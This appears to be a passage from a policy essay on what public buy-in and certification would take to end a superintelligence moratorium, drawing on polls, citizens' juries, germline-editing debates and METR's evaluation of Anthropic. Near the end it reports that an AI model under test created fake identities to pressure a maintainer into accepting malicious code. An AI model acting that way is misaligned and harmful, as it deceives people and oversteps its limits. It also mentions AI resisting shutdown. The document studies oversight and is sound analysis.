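The institute also reported that only 5% supported the status quo, referring to those who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Roughly another 11% chose normal business processes, which arguably better describes what AI companies were doing. When Max Tegmark said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", the figure included this 11%, along with respondents who were unsure or gave ambiguous answers.

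The poll's evidence about informed approval is mixed. The firm quizzed people on what AI can already do, and 72% of those with high scores were not bought in, against 49% of those with low scores. Knowledge may make people more cautious, but the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so anyone who had read about the dangers would tend to score well. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less cautious, with 46% supporting unrestricted development. A government that wanted to count only informed opinion could therefore get either result, depending on how it defined "informed".

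### How wording moves the result

Newer polls confirm that Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center ran in late September 2026. In it, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. The institute's 64% came from a different question, so the match is a coincidence. AP-NORC draws its respondents from a panel that it recruits by random sampling. Many cheaper polls use people who signed up to take surveys online, and their margins of error do not account for ways these people may differ from other adults. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an October survey in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

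But unease about a technology is compatible with several policies, and which one people choose depends heavily on the alternatives they see. The clearest test is *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters from an opt-in panel. It described a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

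Of the same voters, 82% also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Since 66% preferred standards to a ban, at least 48% must have given both answers. The standards in the question included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, so a voter could reasonably think they would achieve the same thing as the ban. People also tend to agree with a pollster's statements, which probably raised the 82% somewhat.

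Two other polls used different formats. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked in 2025 about a pause that "some experts have proposed". In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* gave people four options for the pace of development.

| Poll | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Agree or disagree: no smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
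| Verasight, summer 2025 | Temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of AI | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |

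Support for something like a moratorium ranges from 21% to 82%. Part of this range is explained by differences in the systems people were asked about, but support for the AI Policy Institute's ban differed by 42 points between two pairings that used the same wording for the ban. When people can choose a middle course, most do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

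Campaigners on either side can exploit this. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of voters backed the Sanders and Casar proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. An AI company could reply, just as accurately, that voters prefer standards to a temporary ban by three to one. During a moratorium, the company could use that result to argue that the public had already agreed to replace the moratorium with regulation.

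A poll meant to end a moratorium should therefore specify what would follow it. Voters who would oppose lifting a prohibition with nothing to replace it might support replacing it with strict licensing. The poll should also ask the question in several wordings that both sides accept as fair. "Strong" buy-in could then mean majority support under every wording, which is a harder test than a high score on one question. None of the polls in the table comes close to measuring strong buy-in in this sense, because none asked people to imagine that scientists had reached a consensus and then decide whether the prohibition should end.

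### What an election can reveal about one issue

A candidate who opposes a moratorium can win an election even when most voters want to keep it, because each voter has one vote and many concerns. Suppose that 70 of 100 voters want to keep the moratorium, but only 10 of the 100 choose a candidate on that basis, and they split 7 to 3 for keeping it. The other 90 vote on the economy and prefer the candidate who happens to oppose the moratorium, by 55 to 35. That candidate wins by 58 to 42. Because an election has real consequences and far more participants than a poll, the winner might treat the victory as public consent to end the moratorium, although 70% of the voters want to keep it.

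As a campaign issue, AI has had few better chances to influence an election than the American midterms of November 2026. Candidates of both parties campaigned on it, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) noted how prominent data centres had become in major races. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Because 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans, someone could present the result as a vote to slow it down.

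There is little evidence for that interpretation. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Voters also had trouble telling the parties apart on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The AI Policy Institute found that 84% of one party's voters and 83% of the other's agreed that smarter-than-human AI should be built only when companies can control it. When supporters of both parties want the same policy, an election result can't show how many people want it.

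Much of the campaigning was also about electricity bills, jobs and children's use of chatbots. A vote cast in anger about a nearby data centre does not show what the voter thinks about superintelligence, let alone about when a prohibition should end. Elections can still change policy. Transformer's analysis also concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, and that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well. But the new Congress will have to find out what voters want from AI in another way. A referendum would separate the question from other issues, but it would not show how much voters knew about it or settle what authority the result should have.

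### Citizens' juries

Mini-publics are meant to measure informed approval. Organisers choose citizens by lot, give them time and evidence, and ask for a judgement. The most common small version is the citizens' jury. According to *Evaluating the use of citizens’ juries in food policy*, British juries typically have 12 to 16 members, and an American centre recommends 18 to 24. Specialists give evidence and answer questions, facilitators run the discussion, and the jurors then write recommendations for policymakers.

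Hearing evidence can change opinions a great deal. *Involving a Citizens’ Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer* describes a jury on the PSA blood test, which can detect prostate cancer early but also leads to unnecessary treatment. Beforehand, 71% of the jurors thought the test was useful and 60% would have recommended it to a relative. Afterwards, the figures were 31% and 15%. All ten men on the jury had been willing to take the test, but only one still was afterwards. Fifteen people answered the first questionnaire and thirteen the second, so the percentages are rough, but a shift that large is unlikely to be due to chance. An ordinary poll would have recorded majority support for a test that people turned against after hearing the evidence.

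Juries have also considered genome editing, which means altering DNA at chosen points. *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* draws on an Australian jury from a project that ran from 2020 to 2022. The organisers asked under what conditions human genome editing might be acceptable. In September 2022, a British jury of 21 people with personal experience of genetic conditions met for four days near Cambridge to consider editing human embryos. A large majority voted that in some circumstances the government should consider changing the law to allow editing for serious conditions.

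That vote is better evidence of what affected families want than of what Britain wants. The organisers had good reasons to consult people who live with these conditions, but a jury meant to measure public support needs members who resemble the public. The questions also matter, because a juror who objects to all editing can answer "under what conditions" only by rejecting the premise. A jury on superintelligence should consider whether to build it at all before it considers any conditions.

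Even a perfectly representative jury is a very small sample. If the public is evenly divided, a jury of 20 will split 14 to 6 or wider, in either direction, about one time in nine by chance. The result is even less certain in practice because jurors hear the same witnesses and persuade each other, so their votes aren't independent. Organisers could run ten juries in different places with different witnesses and compare the results. If nine of them reached the same conclusion, that would be fairly strong evidence of what informed citizens think.

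A vote by a citizens' jury to end the moratorium would still not show that the public supports ending it. The jurors would have changed their minds over four days of hearings that everyone else missed, and the rest of the country might remain opposed. A better-designed jury could not settle whether to follow the opinions people hold now or the ones they would hold after study, because that is a question about authority. The safest course for a moratorium is to require support both from a jury and in polls. A jury could test whether the support found in polls lasts once people have studied the evidence, and polls could test whether the jury's reasons persuade anyone who missed the hearings.

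### "Broad societal consensus" on edited children

The longest-running argument about a condition like the one in the 2025 statement concerns germline editing, which changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos so that children inherit the change and can pass it on. In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on the subject in Washington. Its organising committee declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The committee wanted the discussion to include patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders and the general public as well as scientists. It did not specify who would decide whether a consensus existed.

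The second condition lasted fourteen months, until a committee of the two American academies concluded in February 2017 that clinical trials of heritable editing "should be permitted" for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, who had helped to write the 2015 statement, points out in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (2017) that the committee asked the public only whether editing should extend from treating disease to enhancing healthy people. The committee no longer asked whether anyone should edit embryos for treatment. Most of its members had not signed the earlier statement and were free to drop what their predecessors had promised.

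*Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (2018) recounts that the German Ethics Council noticed a change in the default. Heritable editing had been impermissible as long as the risks were unknown, but was becoming permissible if researchers could determine the risks accurately. The old default puts the burden on people who want to proceed, while the new one leaves opponents with no grounds for objection once the technical work is done.

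In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Critics around the world accused him of violating an international consensus. In an essay in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing*, Baylis asks which consensus they meant. There was some political agreement on prohibition. In a 2014 survey of 39 countries, 25 banned the practice by law and four more in guidelines. Scientists disagreed about whether to proceed. Many critics quoted the 2015 condition of societal consensus, but a second summit, also held in November 2018, omitted it and called for a "translational pathway" to clinical use. Soon afterwards, the heads of the American and Chinese academies called for broad scientific consensus instead.

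In March 2019 Eric Lander, Baylis and other researchers proposed a formal moratorium in the journal *Nature*. All countries would forbid clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years, while laboratory research continued. After that, each country could decide for itself. According to BioEdge's *When should scientists proceed with heritable genetic engineering?* (2025), a government would first announce its intention and discuss it internationally. It would then evaluate the scientific, medical, social and moral issues, determine that the use was justified, and conclude that there was broad societal consensus both on editing at all and on the particular use.

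This proposal improves on the 2015 condition by setting a date and by requiring consensus within a nation rather than worldwide. Its weakness is that the government that wants to proceed would also judge whether the public agrees. Because the proposal did not say how to measure agreement, such a government could treat a favorable poll as proof.

The ethicist Owen Schaefer also objected to the proposal in *A case against a moratorium on germline gene editing* (2019). He asks why, if researchers need a societal consensus before they may proceed, a moratorium should not need one too. Its proponents had not consulted the public, and leading scientists were divided. The usual answer is that caution should prevail until people have decided, because a mistake could affect every later generation. Schaefer replies that the societal risk is large only if editing spreads quickly, which regulation could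 prevent. That reply is reasonable for embryo editing, where each case produces one child, but it would be much weaker for a technology that could do worldwide harm the first time somebody built it.

Governments never adopted the five-year moratorium, which would have run out in 2024. In May 2025 organisations representing the cell and gene therapy field, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a new ten-year moratorium. Their members treat patients without altering the DNA those patients pass on, so they probably also wanted the public to distinguish their work from embryo editing. No binding international moratorium has followed, and prohibition still depends on national rules. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021, and British law forbids it. The US Congress uses spending laws to stop officials from reviewing any proposed trial. Private interest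 has grown, and in 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

Eleven years after the summit, nobody has found a broad societal consensus in favour of heritable editing or established a procedure for finding one. The consensus condition did not hold the field back much, since the safety problems alone would have ruled out responsible clinical use. So the case does not show what would happen if scientists solved those problems and only the consensus condition remained unmet.

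### Is such a consensus possible?

Many bioethicists think the condition could never have been met. R. Alta Charo, who co-chaired the 2017 committee, called a global consensus "simply impossible" and asked whether anyone would calculate it by polling or voting. Carolyn Riley Chapman argues in The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don’t Expect ‘Broad Societal Consensus’* that even one country could not reach consensus. Some people regard an embryo as a person and would object to discarding any, however safe the procedure became. Others would allow editing for serious diseases but disagree about which diseases are serious.

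Baylis replies that consensus requires more than a majority but less than unanimity. She borrows the philosopher John Beatty's idea of a decision that people let stand, which dissenters can accept without changing their minds. In a Navajo practice that Beatty describes, people keep discussing an issue until they all agree or the opponents see no further point in pressing their case. Quakers similarly look for the direction the group as a whole should take, without requiring every member to agree fully. Baylis expects any such agreement to be fragile, since a new event or belief can upset it and force people to negotiate again.

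This makes consensus more achievable but harder to tell from acquiescence. Opponents may stop arguing because they had a fair hearing, or because they are tired and outspent. Baylis mentions a third model, from a women's peace camp in the 1980s, which held that it had reached consensus if nobody felt that others had misunderstood her position or denied it a proper hearing. Pollsters could help distinguish consensus from acquiescence by asking the losing side whether they felt understood and properly heard. If 30% of the public opposed ending a moratorium but most of them thought the process had been fair, buy-in would be much stronger than if the same 30% felt cheated.

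Baylis also argues from precedent, noting that societies have agreed not to clone human beings and not to grow embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days. But the cloning agreement is a prohibition, and ending a moratorium requires people to agree to permit something. The 14-day rule does permit research, but many Americans reject all research that destroys embryos, and Congress still refuses to fund it. In 2021, the main international society of stem cell researchers relaxed its backing for the 14-day limit, which does support the prediction that such agreements are fragile.

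In *Heritable genome editing and cognitive biases*, the legal scholar Kerry Macintosh (2022) argues that permission is harder because people favour the status quo simply for being the status quo and give bad news more weight than good. He Jiankui's reckless experiment was the first thing most people heard about edited children. A moratorium would make both biases worse, because it would mark the technology as dangerous and deprive the public of any examples of it working well. People would then never reach a consensus in favour, even for correcting a mutation that kills. Macintosh would have regulators approve heritable editing on safety and efficacy, as they do with drugs, while society goes on debating and passes further laws if it wants them. Macintosh defends this approach as democratic because elected legislators wrote the laws that regulators apply.

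The argument is right that waiting for public approval can prevent the events that would produce it. American opinion of in vitro fertilisation became much warmer after the first healthy baby was born in 1978, and a moratorium that waited for approval could have prevented the birth that helped to produce it. But the evidence does not support the conclusion that consent is out of reach. *Survey on the perception of germline genome editing among the general public* (Uchiyama, Nagai and Muto, 2018) covered 10,881 adults in Japan, where the government had ruled out editing the human germline. Respondents generally accepted editing genes related to disease, though many worried about the risks and many did not understand the technology. This falls short of informed approval, but if people were strongly biased toward the status quo, they should have rejected editing.

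Experience does not always win people over. Americans like AI less after several years of using it and seeing its benefits. A preference for the status quo can also be reasonable, since a careful person hesitates before an irreversible step. Macintosh would need a way to distinguish that person from one who merely dislikes change, which a count of yes and no answers cannot do. A moratorium should instead exempt some research and let the public see it. Successful edits in animals, or in patients whose children would not inherit the change, would give people something other than He's experiment to judge by.

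Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, in *Germline genome editing* (2021), propose replacing public consensus with an "informed adaptive consensus" among scientists, clinicians and others directly involved, who would revise it as knowledge grows. They object that "broad societal consensus" is presented as including everyone when poverty and circumstance shut much of the world out of the discussion. They are right about the exclusion, but a consensus of insiders excludes even more people. It would also make the second condition of the 2025 statement repeat the first. *Human genome editing* (2020) suggests promising people a chance to take part and be heard, without promising that they will agree. Organisers can keep that promise, but if hearing people were the only requirement, a government could end a moratorium against the wishes of nearly everyone it had heard.

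### Technologies that nobody approved in advance

A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had ever met the conditions of the 2025 statement, with examples in mind from the printing press to the mobile phone. Nobody voted on these technologies, and they alarmed many people. Aviation fits the pattern too. Mahoney and Siegal (2018) contrast the rush to exploit powered flight in the early twentieth century with the hesitation and fear over heritable editing. If inventors had needed strong public buy-in first, the argument goes, people would have lost most of what they now value, because they came to approve of these technologies only by using them.

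This is mostly right as history, and it is a good reason not to demand prior approval for ordinary inventions, but there are exceptions. The British Parliament voted in 2015 to allow mitochondrial donation, a fertility technique that produces heritable changes, before any British clinic had used it. Drug companies need a regulator's permission before they sell a drug, and the public seems to want something similar for AI companies. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

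The bigger difference is that people could give or withhold their approval of aeroplanes after they were introduced. Someone who distrusted them in 1920 could take the train, and when enough people chose to fly, their tickets were a kind of consent. An airline that frightened its passengers lost money and had to improve. A superintelligence that escaped control would affect even people who had never used it, and they could not withdraw their consent by refusing to use it. People therefore have to approve such a technology beforehand, if at all.

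The objection still has some force against the strongest meaning of buy-in. Parliaments and regulators have approved technologies in advance, and majorities have told pollsters that they accept one. But a whole society, including its habitual dissenters, has hardly ever agreed to a powerful new technology before anyone had used it. Nobody can estimate how long a moratorium that required such agreement would last, and its supporters should say so when they propose it.

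## Bodies that certify the conditions

However expert agreement or public support is measured, someone has to review the results and formally declare that the condition is met. This is certification. A certifier answers a question of fact, and the answer has a legal consequence. An adviser, by contrast, gives an opinion that others may ignore. A decision-maker chooses whether to end the moratorium and may keep it in place despite a favourable finding, as the whaling commission did after hearing from its scientists.

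In 1977, under the safety rules that had replaced the moratorium on recombinant DNA, the biologist Axel Ullrich copied the rat insulin gene in bacteria at a San Francisco laboratory. An expert committee had provisionally approved the carrier molecule he used, but its approval was only advice, and the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not yet certified the carrier. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's history for the US bioethics commission, recounts that Ullrich learned of the mistake afterwards, destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier. Certification gave the laboratory a clear rule, but following it slightly increased the risk in this case because the certified carrier was technically inferior and less safe.

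### What a certifier needs

A certifier needs a question with a yes-or-no answer. "Is superintelligence safe?" is a poor one, because the answer depends on how much risk people should accept, and a panel of engineers would have to rely on its own view of that. "Did at least 90% of the experts on this list agree with this sentence in two surveys a year apart?" is much better. The people who write the law then make the hard choices about the list, the sentence and the percentage, and they can defend those choices to voters.

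The certifier also needs evidence that does not depend on the applicant's goodwill. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after letting Boeing employees do much of the checking. Boeing staff misled the agency about when a new automatic system could push the plane's nose down, and that system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

A certifier's independence depends on its funding and appointments. If an applicant can cut off its funds, or a minister can replace its members just before a ruling, people will reasonably distrust the result. The source of the money matters less than who controls it. The Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but those companies owe the fees by law and cannot withhold them after a refusal. AI certifiers probably can't be completely independent, since most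 people who understand the leading systems have worked with the people who build them.

Outsiders can find a certifier's mistakes if it publishes its reasons, and an appeal can correct them. Wisconsin officials ruled in 2002 that the Sacaton mine did not yet qualify and explained which evidence was missing, so the company knew what to look for. Appeals should be open to both sides, because a certifier can be too lenient as well as too strict. Courts can usually check whether a certifier followed the procedure and had evidence for its finding, but judges are reluctant to redo the science.

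A certifier must also be able to withdraw a certificate. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software. With a superintelligence, withdrawal might come too late to matter. A cautious law would therefore require certification in stages, starting with a small, confined system, so that the certifier could still refuse the next stage.

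### Laws that depend on an official's finding

American law has long allowed Congress to pass a statute whose effect depends on a fact that an official finds later. In 1810, Britain and France were both interfering with American shipping. Congress provided that if one of them stopped and the other did not, a ban on trade would revive against the other, and left President James Madison to proclaim when this had happened. Madison announced that France had stopped, which was largely wrong, because the French had gone on seizing American ships. The Supreme Court still accepted the arrangement in *The Brig Aurora* (1813).

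In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court explained that Congress cannot delegate its power to make law, but can pass a law that depends on a fact someone else determines. Congress must also give the official an "intelligible principle" to follow, a loose test that the Court applied again in 2025. A moratorium that ended when a named official found that a stated condition was met would almost certainly pass this test. But Congress could not copy the part of California's nuclear law that lets a single house reject the energy commission's finding, because the Court struck down federal one-house vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress would have to pass a new statute to overrule the official.

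Such a clause can also let one official prolong a prohibition by doing nothing. In 2003 Congress authorised pharmacists and wholesalers to import cheaper prescription drugs from Canada, but only after the Secretary of Health and Human Services certified that this would add no risk to public health and would significantly cut costs. The law set no deadline, and no secretary certified this for almost seventeen years. Alex Azar, who had earlier dismissed importing drugs as a gimmick, did so in September 2020, a few weeks before a presidential election. A better clause would require the official to answer yes or no by a fixed date and to publish the reasons.

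### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe, sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. The child then has DNA from three people, though only 37 of its roughly 20,000 genes come from the donor.

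British law prohibited clinics from using eggs or embryos altered in this way. In 2008 Parliament amended the law to let ministers permit the technique through regulations that both houses had to approve. Several bodies were responsible for deciding whether and how to use that power.

| Task | Who did it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Review the evidence on safety | An expert panel of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the fertility regulator | 2011, 2013, 2014 and 2016 |
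| Consult the public | The regulator, then the Department of Health | 2012 to 2014 |
| Decide whether to allow it | Both houses of Parliament | February 2015 |
| License a clinic | The regulator | March 2017 |
| Approve individual patients | A committee of the regulator | From 2018 |

Before the vote, the panel reported that it had found no evidence that the technique was unsafe, but it never declared the technique safe, and it listed experiments it still wanted to see. The regulator's consultation, which combined workshops, open meetings and a survey of a representative sample, found broad support. When the Department of Health invited comments on draft regulations, most respondents were opposed. Ministers went ahead anyway, which was defensible because people with strong objections are more likely to answer an open invitation than people who are mildly in favour. The House of Commons approved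 the regulations by 382 votes to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48.

The regulator waited for the outstanding experiments before allowing treatment. Its panel recommended cautious use in late 2016, almost two years after Parliament had agreed. Each patient still needed separate approval, based on a significant risk that her children would have a serious disease.

In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the first results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Seven of the 22 women who had started the treatment had given birth to a total of eight children, all of whom were developing normally. The level of faulty mitochondrial DNA was at least 95% lower in six of the children than in the original embryos, and 77% to 88% lower in the other two. Doctors will keep checking whether those levels rise as the children grow.

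This division of labour let members of Parliament settle the moral question without having to judge the embryology, and it let scientists hold back after politicians had approved the technique. It also had drawbacks. Some women grew too old for treatment while they waited, and a single regulator chose the experts, ran the main consultation and issued the licences, so its bias could have affected every stage except the vote. For superintelligence, case-by-case approval is the hardest part to copy. A failure of the technique would have harmed one family, and the regulator could have stopped before approving the next.

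### The Warnock inquiry

The British fertility regulator grew out of an inquiry that some peers now recommend as a model for AI. The philosopher Mary Warnock led a government committee on fertility treatment and embryo research from 1982 to 1984. It proposed a licensing authority and the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. In a House of Lords debate on superintelligence in January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath credited Baroness Harding with the comparison (Hansard, 2026). In this account, Warnock settled the moral question before the technology existed, when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days.

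The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born four years before the committee first met, and scientists had already grown embryos for about a week. But the 14-day rule stayed ahead of the science for three decades, until two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days in 2016. Whether an embryo has passed 14 days is also an unusually good question for a certifier, because anyone can check the answer by counting the days.

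Lord Tarassenko supported a commission on the ethics of superintelligence in the same debate, partly because he thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Such a commission could usefully choose the question that a certifier would later answer, but it could not do the certifying itself. Warnock's committee only advised, and Parliament did not create the licensing authority until 1990, eight years after the inquiry began, whereas AI companies now release new models every few months.

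### The ethics board that lapsed

The American government tried to use a certifier for research on fetuses and embryos, then let it disappear. In 1974 Congress suspended federally funded research on living fetuses until a new national commission made recommendations, which were due in four months. Many scientists feared that the commission would end valuable work, and many opponents expected a whitewash. According to Cook-Deegan, the commission instead found terms that let most of the research continue. Under those terms, a fetus that a woman planned to abort would have the same protection as one she planned to carry to term.

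The commission knew that fixed rules would not suit every case, so it recommended a board to review exceptions. Federal regulations then made the Ethics Advisory Board's review a condition of funding for any IVF research and for fetal research with more than minimal risk. The board sat from 1977 to 1980. It found some IVF research acceptable, but the responsible secretary never accepted its recommendations.

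The board closed because officials diverted its budget to a new presidential commission on bioethics, which could write reports but had no power to review individual proposals. The rule requiring review stayed in force, so the suspension resumed without any official having to announce or defend it.

Attempts to fix this failed for years. Otis Bowen, President Ronald Reagan's health secretary, intended to create a new board but left office just before signing its charter. Congress set up another ethics committee, which operated for eight months and never reached the questions it was supposed to study. Private clinics carried on without federal money. In 1988 Congress's technology analysts observed that by not funding the field, the government had lost its most direct means of influencing it, including its power to prevent unacceptable practices. Congress removed the obstacle in 1993.

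Anyone drafting an AI moratorium should expect somebody to try to stop its certifier from acting. A president who wanted the moratorium to last could leave the certifier's seats empty, and Congress could cut its budget. Letting the moratorium end if the certifier misses its deadline would give opponents of the moratorium a reason to obstruct the certifier too, and would be reckless for a technology that might be impossible to recall. It would be safer to name a substitute in advance, such as a national academy of sciences, and to require the legislature to vote if neither body can act.

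### Government candidates for AI

The federal department proposed in Sanders and Casar's bill would have by far the most legal power of any candidate. According to their early outline, it would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would give it independent scientific and technical advice.

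In this design, the department certifies the conditions with advice from a board of experts. But the president can fire the head of a cabinet department at will, and the outline leaves open who would choose the board and whether the department would have to respond publicly to its advice. A president who had promised voters faster AI could appoint a secretary who ignored the board. Congress could make that harder by giving board members fixed terms and the board its own budget, and by requiring the secretary to publish the board's advice alongside each approval.

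Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, already has the technical skill. Lord Tarassenko pointed out that its safety tests depend on voluntary agreements with AI companies, and asked the government to consider giving it a legal right to examine their models. Without that right, a company that expects a bad result can refuse to be tested.

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the British AI industry. In the same debate, Baroness Neville-Jones mistakenly described it as separate from government and argued that this separation would give its findings weight. To act as a certifier, the institute would need to be more independent of ministers, much as the fertility regulator is.

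Testing can also be dangerous. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that during one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. A body that certifies safety would need someone else to inspect its tests.

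### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evaluation group METR, a private nonprofit, has so far had deeper access to an AI company than any government has reported having. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people from METR were working in Anthropic's offices by October.

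METR had been studying since August how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for a moratorium because a company whose models help build their successors could approach superintelligence before outsiders noticed. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews.

METR published its findings on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks. That score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

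Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Inside access revealed more than the public could have known. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that the private version of the report put the central estimate just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

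METR was still only an adviser. On November 10 Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The company wrote the threshold, judged when it had met it and chose which evidence the public could see.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

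Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research.

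In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argued that some of its safety information could help malicious people and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. It said the redactions in METR's assessment were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who fears a race to superintelligence should take that argument seriously, because publishing ways to speed up research would make the race worse. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

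But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and nobody outside can tell how much of the redacted evidence is dangerous. METR admitted that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. The cancellation shows that the company could decide which questions the evaluators answered, but it is not evidence of a bad result, because METR had not reached any conclusion.

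The blogger SE Gyges had predicted trouble of this sort in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Some METR employees have close friends at AI companies, and the group shares a building with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if it were held to the rules for accountants.

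The charge about authority holds up well, but the charge about independence seems weaker given what METR has published. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claims about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR took no payment for the November assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. According to its list of updates, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it has enough money to risk offending a company. METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

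METR depends on Anthropic for access rather than money. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. An evaluator in that position might soften its wording even without being bribed, and readers would have no way of knowing.

The comparison with banks suggests that a certifier can work with secret evidence if somebody other than the company decides what stays secret. Bank supervisors in the United States also keep their reports on individual banks secret, but the law entitles them to see the records, and the bank can't dismiss them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. A second team of evaluators could also read the hidden evidence and report whether it reached the same conclusions. Irene Solaiman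 of the AI company Hugging Face makes the related point that tests should be repeatable. Legal power does not guarantee effective supervision, though. Federal Reserve supervisors identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but did not force the bank to fix them in time.

### Amodei's proposal

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would make much of this law. Developers of the most advanced AI would have to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit resident evaluators. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

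Amodei still opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. The plan therefore does not meet the conditions of the 2025 statement. Like licensing, it would replace a single finding that superintelligence is safe with smaller findings about particular models.

The wait resembles a short moratorium with a sunset clause. If the evaluators find nothing, or have not finished, the company may presumably go ahead when the time runs out, unless the government steps in. So the length of the wait matters, and METR's assessment at Anthropic gives some idea of what evaluators can do in that time. The work took 78 days, from August 12 to October 29, and METR published a week later, on day 85. A 60-day wait would have ended 18 days before the work was finished. A 90-day wait would have left the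 government five days to read the findings and act.

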